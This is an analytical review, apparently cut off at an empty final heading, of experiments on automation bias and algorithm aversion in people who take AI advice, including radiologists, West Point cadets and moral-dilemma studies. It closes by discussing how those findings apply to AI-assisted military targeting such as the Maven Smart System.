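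These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good recommendations. If the errors did not affect those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. The physicians' twenty hours of training, part of it on critical evaluation, did not protect them from the chatbot's mistakes.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Flawed advice might have hurt untrained physicians even more. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, which would have shown how much of the 14-point gap was harm from bad advice. Part of the gap may come from losing a useful aid, because the physicians with flawed recommendations also missed out on good advice in three cases.

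*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive AI-literacy training. If this training mainly makes doctors more willing to use a model, it would improve their results when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong, so its overall effect would depend on how reliable the model is.

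Kahn herself has warned, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors. The paper, which examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, still recommends training, together with better design and procedures.

### Knowledge of the task

Skill at the task may protect people more than knowledge of AI does. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. As in the aircraft experiment, the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

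| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so their difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists could more often see that a suggestion didn't fit the image. Most aircraft respondents were close to guessing even during practice, so they had little chance of noticing when the algorithm was wrong about a particular aircraft, however much they knew about AI in general.

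Experience did not fully protect people from wrong advice either. The very experienced radiologists, who had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

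## West Point cadets on the same task

To see whether future officers resist wrong advice better than civilians do, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at West Point, who become second lieutenants in the US Army when they graduate. The cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI probably explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which could account for a large part of the difference.

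### The cadets and the comparison group

Before the experiment, Kahn and colleagues saw reasons why officers might defer to AI more than civilians do, and reasons why they might defer less. Officers might defer more because fast-moving combat pushes them to delegate, they know their own limits, and few of them understand the technology. They might defer less because West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and how to use AI responsibly. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public, since military training encourages people to use decision aids.

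In May 2025, the director of West Point's introductory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers. Of these, 236 (44.6%) completed the experiment, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The comparison group was the 702 respondents to the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

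| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Share of women | 28% | 57% |
| Educated in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index, reweighted (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge of AI (0–1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Cadets were more excited about AI than the public was and less likely to call it sinister, but they worried more about its dangers. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Cadets who had done well in practice and doubted that AI was more accurate than people had good reason to keep their first answers.

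### How often wrong advice misled them

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its features. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. A regression in the paper predicts error rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

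Both pairs of percentages describe the same kind of mistake, but they have different denominators. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 mistakes in 516 trials, and the public's 9.0% is 143 in 1,592. Those totals include trials in which the algorithm was right and there was no wrong advice to follow, whereas the regression covers only trials in which it was wrong. Because the computer randomised whether the algorithm was right, it should have been wrong in about half the trials, or 258 of the cadets' and 796 of the public's. Dividing the mistakes by these numbers gives 7.8% and 18.0%, very close to the regression's predictions. The small remaining differences probably come from the regression's control variables and its exclusion of people who did not answer every question.

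Even the second pair understates how readily people gave up right answers, because in some trials the wrong advice confirmed a mistake. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted about 199 right answers from cadets and 414 from the public. Cadets gave up 20 of theirs, or 10%, and the public gave up 143, or 35%. Time pressure may have made the cadets less accurate than in practice, but if they were right only 65% of the time, their estimate rises only from 10% to 12%.

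The gap between the groups is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 of these mistakes. In the regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice are about 61% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%.

### Whether both groups were averse to algorithms

Kahn and colleagues report nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, and that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

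The number of trials casts doubt on both conclusions. According to the paper, the analysis covers trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals seem to include trials in which it agreed. Each person did five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions. That makes about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the reported 516 and 1,592. Keeping only the disagreements should have left about half as many.

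The paper says that it used only the easier rounds. Disagreements from all ten rounds, easy and hard, would also produce totals of about this size, but the cadets' 229 cases of aversion would then mean that at least 44% of their disagreements began with a wrong answer. Their initial answers would have been right at most about 56% of the time, which is unlikely for people who scored 77% in practice.

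If the measure of algorithm aversion includes trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", read that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This would also explain why both groups are so close to 45%. The algorithm was right in about half the trials and people seldom changed their answers, so the measure would be a little below 50% for almost any group.

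The algorithm should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' trials. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, it agreed with them in about 199 of those trials and corrected a mistake in the other 59. If no cadet abandoned a right answer after the algorithm agreed with it, those 199 trials were all counted among the 229 cases of "aversion", and about 30 cases were real rejections of correct advice. The table gives this rough correction for both groups.

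| Estimated from practice accuracy | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it | 10% | 35% |
| Kept a wrong answer when correct advice contradicted it | 51% | 80% |

By these estimates, cadets were better than the public at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this, although they count their result as evidence against the prediction.

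The 51% is very uncertain because it is based on so few trials. It would be about 34% if the algorithm had happened to be right in a dozen more of the cadets' trials, and about 70% if it had been right in a dozen fewer. The public's figures are also odd, because they imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Their accuracy may have improved after practice. If they were right 65% of the time in the easier rounds, they gave up right and wrong answers at the same rate, in about 28% of disagreements. They would then have kept 72% of their wrong answers, still more than the estimate for cadets.

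The advantage in accepting corrections depends on the cadets having been more accurate at first. If the two groups were equally accurate, their aversion rates would be almost the same. The researchers could settle this by reporting how often each group's first answer was wrong and the algorithm's was right.

### How well tested the aid was said to be

Cadets switched more often when the aid was described as high-confidence (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as low-confidence, meaning still in testing (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with advice from an AI algorithm and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant.

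Kahn and colleagues interpret this as the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach, meaning that people's expectations of a system should match its accuracy. The cadets' expectations could not match the accuracy of these aids, because both kinds were right half the time. But the cadets did not know this, and the description was their only information about an aid's quality, so it made sense to use it.

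The cadets' sensitivity to an algorithm's testing may not come from military training. In the full nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found the same sensitivity in people with perfect practice scores, but not in low scorers. The cadets may have shown it because they were good at the task or read the instructions carefully.

Other military personnel have been more suspicious of algorithms. *Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the system explained its recommendations. The cadets only identified an aircraft and never decided whether to fire, so they had less reason for this kind of reluctance.

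The paper gives two overall switching rates for the cadets, 14% in its summary tables and 6.5% in its discussion. The public's rate has the same problem, at 23% in the tables and 11.6% in the discussion. The supplement does not explain either discrepancy. The figures in the tables are the ones to compare with the full survey.

The discrepancy may simply come from an error in the number of rounds used as the denominator. It seems less likely that the discussion counts only changes towards the aid's answer. The other half of the changes would then have come after the aid had agreed, so people would have switched about as often after agreement as after disagreement, and the advice would have had almost no influence on them. Either way, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

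### AI background did not predict mistakes

Cadets knew more about AI than the public did. Thirty-three of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly, while almost nobody in the full survey did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are therefore further along the curve found in the earlier study, in which reliance on AI rises with a little knowledge and falls again with more.

The cadets switched much less often than the public, although according to the curve they should have switched slightly more often. The curve peaks, meaning people should switch most, at an index score of 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the new version of the index, and would average about 0.39 with the original weights, while the public averaged 0.25.

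AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice in the regression that combined both groups. That regression had no squared term, so it did not test for a curved relationship, and its 870 trials were too few to reveal a small effect.

The result makes it less likely that the cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI. If that were the reason, the gap between the groups should shrink once the regression accounts for AI background, but it remained large, at about ten percentage points. West Point might still have taught cadets something that the index does not measure, such as when to check a recommendation.

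### Training or something else

The researchers did not assign anyone to military training, so the gap could come from any difference between a West Point cadet in 2025 and a young survey respondent in 2022. Kahn and colleagues try to rule out some of these differences by controlling for practice score, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background in a regression. None of the controls significantly predicted mistakes, and the gap between cadets and the public remained.

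The most serious alternative explanation is skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets did far better than the public, who did barely better than guessing. In the easier rounds, someone who can recognize the shape of a wing can see when the advice is wrong, whatever they have learned about AI. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had a similar advantage.

Controlling for the practice score does not remove this advantage, because five rounds are too few to measure skill well. In the full survey, people switched on an algorithm's advice 1.1 percentage points less often for each additional practice round they got right. The cadets averaged 1.25 more right answers than the public, which by that estimate would explain only 1.4 points of the gap between their switching rate of 14% and the public's 23%.

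But judging by their spread, about four-fifths of the variation in those scores was luck. If real skill makes people keep their answers, its effect is about five times as large as the effect estimated from the scores, and skill could explain around seven of the nine points. If people instead responded to the score itself, the smaller figure is more accurate. Both estimates are rough because they apply a result from the whole survey to two groups within it.

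Motivation could have affected both skill and reliance. The cadets were volunteers, and more than half of those invited did not complete the experiment. Kahn and colleagues point out that the course is compulsory for all cadets, so the invitation was not limited to people with a particular interest. But those who took part may still have been unusually conscientious or interested in AI. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since their course director invited them at the end of an academic year whose theme at West Point was "The Human and the Machine".

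If some members of the public answered carelessly, the cadets could seem better at judging AI only because they paid more attention. Carelessness could also explain why the description of the aid made so little difference to the public.

The three years between the surveys matter less for the task than for attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft by its shape does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed enough to affect the result. The first point is sound, but the second is less convincing here because the comparison group is university-educated people under 26, who are more likely than average to have taken up new AI tools. The researchers accept that the spread of these tools since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. Students surveyed in 2025 might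 have been more wary of an algorithm's advice, or more comfortable with it.

Nationality is harder to assess because the cadets attended an American academy, the comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not control for country. Comparing the cadets with only the Americans in that group would help check its effect, but there may be too few Americans. If each country contributed equally, the group has about 78 Americans, who together would have received wrong advice from an algorithm in fewer than 90 of the easier rounds. The difference in the share of women is less of a concern because the regression controls for sex.

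Training remains a plausible explanation. All cadets study military technology and decision-making, and they have reason to take the subject seriously because they expect to use such systems in combat. But the experiment did not record what training each cadet had received, and it included no untrained cadets for comparison. It therefore cannot establish the claim in Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The article also describes the mistake as trusting a "mistaken chatbot", although participants only read a short statement attributed to an AI algorithm.

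Horowitz was more careful when he told Defense One that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias could be effective. He also said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and officers later in their careers.

Those experiments would show how far the result extends within the military, but would not separate the effect of training from that of skill or motivation. To control for skill and motivation, researchers could give American university students the task in the same month and for the same reward, with enough practice to match the cadets' accuracy. To test the effect of training, West Point could randomly choose which cadets take an AI course first, and give both groups the aircraft task before the second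 group starts the course.

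## When the advice concerns how many civilian deaths to accept

In the drone and aircraft experiments, every answer was right or wrong. But an officer who knows who is at a site may still have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for a military gain, and nobody can check that decision against a known answer. Researchers in the United States and Belgium have asked cadets to make such decisions with advice from a robot or an AI system. Others have tested how civilians respond to AI advice on moral dilemmas.

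Without a correct answer, researchers cannot count cases of automation bias or algorithm aversion. If a cadet accepts more civilian deaths after a robot recommends it, this suggests that the advice influenced him, not that he made a mistake. The rule for when to switch doesn't help either, because it compares the adviser's chance of being right with the cadet's own. Some people would say that one option is wrong, for instance because soldiers may never save themselves at the expense of civilians. They may be right, but they would have to argue for it on moral grounds.

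A change of mind is also harder to interpret. In response to the advice, someone may decide that the total number of deaths matters more than they had thought, notice a figure they had overlooked, or simply defer to the adviser.

### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a humanoid robot assistant and 21 a human who did the same job.

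At the end of the three months, the cadets read about a war between unnamed countries and chose one of five outcomes. The five-outcome scale comes from earlier work by Guzmán and colleagues, who wanted to let people compromise instead of making them answer yes or no.

| Score | Outcome | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers die, all civilians live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers die, most civilians live | 6 million |
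| 3 | Soldiers and civilians share the deaths | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians die, most soldiers live | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians die, all soldiers live | 4 million |

The outcome with the fewest deaths is therefore the one in which every civilian dies, and saving every civilian means two million more deaths in total.

Each cadet answered three times, first before receiving any advice. The assistant then gave written advice to minimise total deaths (option 5), and the cadet answered again. Next, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths (option 1), and the cadet gave a final answer. Neither message contained new facts about the war.

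| | Robot assistant (41 cadets) | Human assistant (21 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the second advice | 18 | 10 |
| Median score at first | 2 | 2 |
| Median score after the first advice | 3 | 3 |
| Median final score | 2 | 1 |

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The paper's test statistic implies that at most three of them moved away from the assistant's recommendation. The 48% slightly understates the advice's influence because it includes cadets who started at option 5 and so could not move toward it. Tossell and colleagues report that 39% of first answers were at the two ends of the scale, in almost equal numbers. That would put up to a dozen cadets at option 5 and raise the rate among the others to about 60%, but the average first score of 2.3 suggests that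 fewer than a dozen started there.

The second advice led 34 cadets to change their answers, and all of them accepted fewer civilian deaths than before. They included 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers after the first advice. Of those 30, 16 returned to their original answer.

The other 14 ended with a different position from the one they started with, and Tossell and colleagues describe them as having integrated the advice into a lasting change. Thirteen of the 14 ended more protective of civilians, and one ended less protective. Six more cadets, who had ignored the first advice and moved only after the second, also ended more protective, so 19 in all had shifted in line with the last advice they received. The recommendation to minimise total deaths therefore had a lasting effect in its own direction on one cadet out of 62.

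### What the cadets gave as their reasons

The cadets explained their second and third answers in their own words, and two researchers sorted the explanations by theme. Of the 62 cadets, 29 mentioned minimising deaths or completing the mission after the first advice, and 17 did after the second. The number who mentioned a duty to protect civilians rose from 20 to 35. Mentions of a soldier's duty to bear the risks of war rose from 9 to 18, and several cadets wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not.

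Some cadets accepted only part of the first recommendation. One chose "the next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". On a yes-or-no question, this cadet would have counted as rejecting the advice completely.

Cadets who worked with the robot often said they distrusted its morals. One wrote that it was a computer program that "does not know moral correctness". Another found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. One cadet called the human assistant an idiot and another could not remember who he was, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. Despite these doubts, cadets changed their answers about as often on the robot's advice as on the human's.

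Responses in which cadets said they were just following the assistant never made up more than 8% of the total. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations, rather than producing unthinking obedience. That is possible, but the cadets wrote their explanations after choosing, and few future officers would want to admit that they had let a machine decide how many civilians should die. A cadet who gave way and then looked for a justification would probably have written the same things as one who was persuaded.

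The paper draws two further conclusions from these explanations that the counts do not support. It concludes that cadets trusted the assistant significantly less after the second advice. Mentions of trust or reliance fell from 11 to 6, but even if no cadet had started mentioning them after the second advice, chance would produce a change that lopsided about 6% of the time. The paper also concludes that cadets processed the robot's advice more analytically than the human's. After the first advice, 49% of the robot group and 43% of the human group mentioned minimising deaths, a difference of two or three people.

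### How far the advice explains the changes

No cadets answered the question three times without advice, so there is no baseline for spontaneous changes of mind. But wavering alone would have moved answers in both directions, and almost all the changes after each message went the way the assistant recommended. This is good evidence that the messages had some effect, but weaker evidence of its size, because cadets could easily see which way each message was supposed to push them.

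Every cadet received the advice in the same order, which makes the second set of changes hard to interpret. Cadets may have returned to protecting civilians because they had believed in it all along, because the argument for it is more persuasive, or because that argument came last. Giving half of the cadets the advice in the opposite order would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers cannot tell whether the three months of teamwork mattered either, because every cadet had worked with the robot for that long. Cadets who first met the robot on the day of the dilemma might have followed its advice just as often. The advice also arrived as text, so the robot's physical presence may have contributed little to its effect.

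The dilemma was unlike any decision a young officer would make. It involved millions of deaths, certain outcomes and no legal adviser, and the cadets' choices had no consequences. The cadets also had some training in ethics, which might have made them firmer than other people or more used to considering both sides of a case.

The comparison between robot and human is less certain than the nearly identical percentages suggest. Failing to find a difference between two small groups does not show that they are alike, so Tossell and colleagues planned an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case 0.75 points on the five-point scale. The paper gives no result for this test and reports only ordinary tests, which found no significant difference. The margin was also wide, given that the first advice moved the median answer by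 just one point.

A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in how many cadets changed their answers, from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to about 27 in the robot's. The paper's conclusion that robots can influence moral judgments "as effectively as human advisors" is therefore stronger than its evidence.

### An aggressive AI and a conservative one

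Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and their colleagues have used a different approach, in which the advice comes from an AI with a leaning of its own. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI support, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Some trials were morally difficult, and two other types posed no moral conflict.

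The decisions have no correct answer, so the experiment compares how often the same people attack with each AI. If they attack more often with one than with the other in comparable situations, the AI must have influenced them. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system's input influenced decisions in the morally difficult trials. They do not report in their abstract how large the effect was, or whether the aggressive AI encouraged attacks more than the conservative one discouraged them. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when they worked with either AI.

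The group had developed the task in a pilot study with 31 cadets. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) showed them a radar-like grid with at most one enemy and 100 groups of ten allies. In the morally difficult trials, leaving the enemy alone would result in five allied deaths, while attacking would expose 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies to a risk of death between 10% and 50%. The scenario involved no civilians. In one block, the cadets had only a basic visual aid. In another, they also saw a scale showing the risk to allies. In a third, the system recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses.

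The pilot shows why it matters whether an AI leans towards or against attacking. With 20 allies at a 40% risk, an attack would kill eight on average, so the system recommended holding back. With 20 allies at a 10% risk, it would kill two on average, so the system recommended attacking. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and risks, attacking had lower expected losses in seven, holding back did in seven, and one was a tie. The cadets attacked in 54% of the difficult trials, about as often as someone who always minimised expected losses would. Even if they had always followed the system, their overall attack rate would have been almost unchanged, so the lack of a significant effect on that rate is not surprising. The effect of an AI that consistently favoured or consistently opposed attacking would be much easier to detect.

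A better measure in the pilot is how often cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses. Across all types of trial, they did so 94.1% of the time with the basic aid, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. Salatino and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations change moral choices, but the improvement over the basic aid could be due to chance. The task also had something close to a correct answer, since only allied lives were at stake and the cadets just had to estimate which choice would save more of them. Tossell's cadets also had to decide how much a civilian's life should count against a soldier's, which they could not calculate from expected losses.

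*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up with 36 cadets and officers in which civilians and infrastructure were at risk as well as allies. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI. Participants attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, and the paper reports no effect of the AI on how often they attacked. As in the pilot, an overall attack rate could hide some influence if the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes advised against it.

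The Belgian experiments agree most clearly that participants felt less responsible when the AI gave them more help. On a scale from −100 to 100, cadets in the pilot rated their responsibility at 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. In the follow-up, the average fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and time pressure lowered it by another two or three points. These ratings do not show that participants thought less carefully or chose worse. People who receive advice may reasonably feel that they share the decision, and none of these experiments included a human adviser for comparison.

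The researchers also indirectly measured participants' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something oneself. People tend to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect, so participants estimated the time between their decision and a tone. In the pilot, the estimates suggested that cadets had a weaker sense of agency in morally difficult trials than in the others, but in the experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs, they suggested a stronger one. The amount of help from the system made no difference to the estimates in the pilot.

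### Whether AI advice moves people more than human advice

When asked directly, people say they would rather have moral advice from a human. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which 2,604 participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. They were especially wary of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, which favors whatever produces the best overall result. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human.

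People who actually receive advice seem to care much less about where it comes from. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked US adults to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter, and the stranger was the more suitable applicant. Others chose which of two people should get a place on a kidney transplant list, or which of two suspicious firms to raid. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable, or that it was not. Each participant's adviser was either an impartial human or an algorithm that imitated the judgments of impartial humans.

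Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they would choose the stranger. They had given no answer before the advice, so the researchers measured its influence by comparing people randomly given opposite advice. This avoids counting changes of mind caused only by being asked again. Among the 633 people analysed, approval for favouring the friend lowered the rating by 16 points when it came from the human and by 13 when it came from the algorithm. The difference was not significant. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points more influence for the human to about 7 points more for the algorithm.

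Krügel and colleagues then tried to make people distrust the algorithm. In one experiment, they told participants that nobody knew what its advice was based on, and participants followed it anyway. In another, the human adviser was a convicted criminal and the algorithm imitated convicted criminals. The human's advice no longer had a detectable effect, but the algorithm's still did. This is the clearest case in which a machine kept its influence when a comparable person lost it. Participants may have felt that a criminal's bad character did not carry over to software trained on people like him. They may also have paid little attention to the source of the algorithm's judgments.

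In the German doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) used the advice-and-revision design for moral questions, with advice from either an AI or a human. Participants kept their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had similar effects. The same was true in three other experiments in the dissertation, including one in which an AI and a human gave conflicting advice at the same time. Participants in that experiment went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it.

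Wolff also found that, in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice to respect a moral rule against harm reliably changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. People who had first chosen to sacrifice someone were particularly likely to reconsider when an adviser objected. This offers some support for the idea that Tossell's cadets returned to protecting civilians because that recommendation was more persuasive, and not only because it came last. But utilitarian advice had moved almost half of those cadets a few minutes earlier. The five-point scale may explain part of the difference, since it let cadets move partway toward the utilitarian option without choosing to sacrifice every civilian.

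The advice seems to sway people even when it comes without reasons. Tossell's assistants recommended a goal without defending it, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports the same result from an experiment on whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

Together, these experiments give no reason to think that people generally follow an AI more than a human on moral questions. The best estimate is that the two have about the same influence when they give the same advice and people have no reason to doubt either. The evidence comes mostly from civilians, because Tossell's groups were small and the Belgian experiments had no human adviser. It also comes from imaginary cases in which the adviser was a few lines of text. The Israeli study that Schneier cites suggests that military personnel using a realistic targeting aid may be warier of its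 advice.

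## How far the results apply to real targeting decisions

Holbrook and colleagues write that their drone task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". They call for studies with realistic tasks and with soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff. The aircraft task looks more military, but there too one person working alone classifies one object at a time.

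We can learn something about real decisions from an artificial task if the differences between the two don't affect how people treat advice. Several of the differences here probably do, some by making people more likely to follow the advice and others by making them less likely to.

### The Maven Smart System

US forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance data and other intelligence, and proposes targets. Before the war, Maven and Claude, the Anthropic language model inside it, generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in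 38 days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

There is no public figure for how often those humans reject Maven's proposals. Cooper did not name the AI systems his command uses, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) notes. Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate of 2% could mean either that the operators were careless or that the system was excellent.

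The table compares the experiments with what is known or likely about real targeting decisions. The last column gives a judgment about whether each difference would make real operators follow an AI's advice more or less often than participants did.

| Feature | Drone and aircraft experiments | Targeting with a system like Maven | Probable effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Remember a symbol or recognise a shape | Assess a proposed target using many sources | Less if there is time to check, more if not |
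| First judgment | The participant's | Often the machine's | More |
| Training | None, or unfinished officer training | Military staff | Less |
| Accuracy of the aid | 50% | Unpublished, presumably much higher | More |
| Share of true enemies | About half in the drone task | Unpublished, probably most proposed targets | More, for advice to strike |
| Feedback | None during the advised rounds | Strike assessments and occasional inquiries | Probably more |
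| Reviewers | One | Usually several | Unclear |
| Consequences | None | Deaths | Less, for advice to strike |

### Who identifies the target first, and how long the check takes

Participants in both experiments made an initial decision before they saw any advice, whereas a real system may point to something nobody has noticed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

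The people in that case had no earlier decision of their own to defend. In the experiment on predicting rearrest, people who saw the AI's recommendation straight away were further from the appropriate level of reliance than people who first made their own prediction. Real operators might therefore defer to an AI more readily than the drone participants did.

Real operators may also have less time than the drone participants, who could study the photograph for as long as they liked. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes a military aim of classifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour. Kahn and colleagues report that a Maven team of twenty in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. If twenty people shared the 1,000 classifications equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. In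 O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein warns that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target.

The pace of strikes is a poor measure of how long anyone spent on each one, because planners had prepared many of the targets in Iran before the war. It is also uncertain whether haste makes people defer more to an AI. Respondents in the aircraft experiment switched more when they had less time, but those rounds were also harder in other ways. The Belgian experiment that compared 15 seconds with 4 found that the AI did not affect how often participants attacked.

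### When the aid is usually right

The robot and the aircraft algorithm were right half the time, and no army would knowingly accept that accuracy from a targeting system. Holbrook and colleagues say they set out to study unreliable AI, in cases where people would do better without it.

Suppose instead that an aid proposes 1,000 targets and is right about 95% of them. It makes 50 errors, and the outcome depends on how many of those the operator catches. The table gives three possibilities. The second row uses rates estimated from the first drone experiment, where, in their final decisions, participants rejected about 34% of the robot's wrong verdicts and 9% of its right ones. The third row assumes an operator who always follows her own judgment, is right 72% of the time, and makes errors that are independent of the aid's.

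| What the operator does | Errors caught, out of 50 | Sound targets rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Behaves like the drone participants | 17 | about 84 |
| Always follows her own judgment | 36 | 266 |

Approving everything produces the fewest mistakes in total, but 50 of them are strikes on the wrong people or places. Someone who thinks a wrong strike is more than about five times as bad as a missed target should prefer the second operator. A better procedure would be to investigate when the third operator disagrees, rather than treat her disagreement as final. She would send 302 proposals for a second look, and about one in eight would be a real error. Participants in the drone experiments could not ask for a second look.

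The 34% is only an illustration, because people who meet an error in every second case may be more alert than people who meet one in twenty. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This suggests that an operator with a dependable aid would catch a smaller share of its errors. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias, but the aids differed in consistency as well as average accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

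How often a "95% accurate" system proposes wrong targets also depends on what share of the people or buildings it scans are real targets. If software scans 100,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are military, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 950 military buildings and 4,950 civilian ones, so 84% of its proposed targets are wrong. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives a false positive rate of 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected militants as targets in Gaza. That could mean that 10% of the people it flagged were not militants, or that it flagged 10% of all non-militants, which would be far more people.

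If most entries on a system's list are real targets, its operators have good reason to expect the next one to be real too. That should make them quicker to approve a strike, but neither experiment tested this by varying the share of enemies.

### Errors that come in clusters

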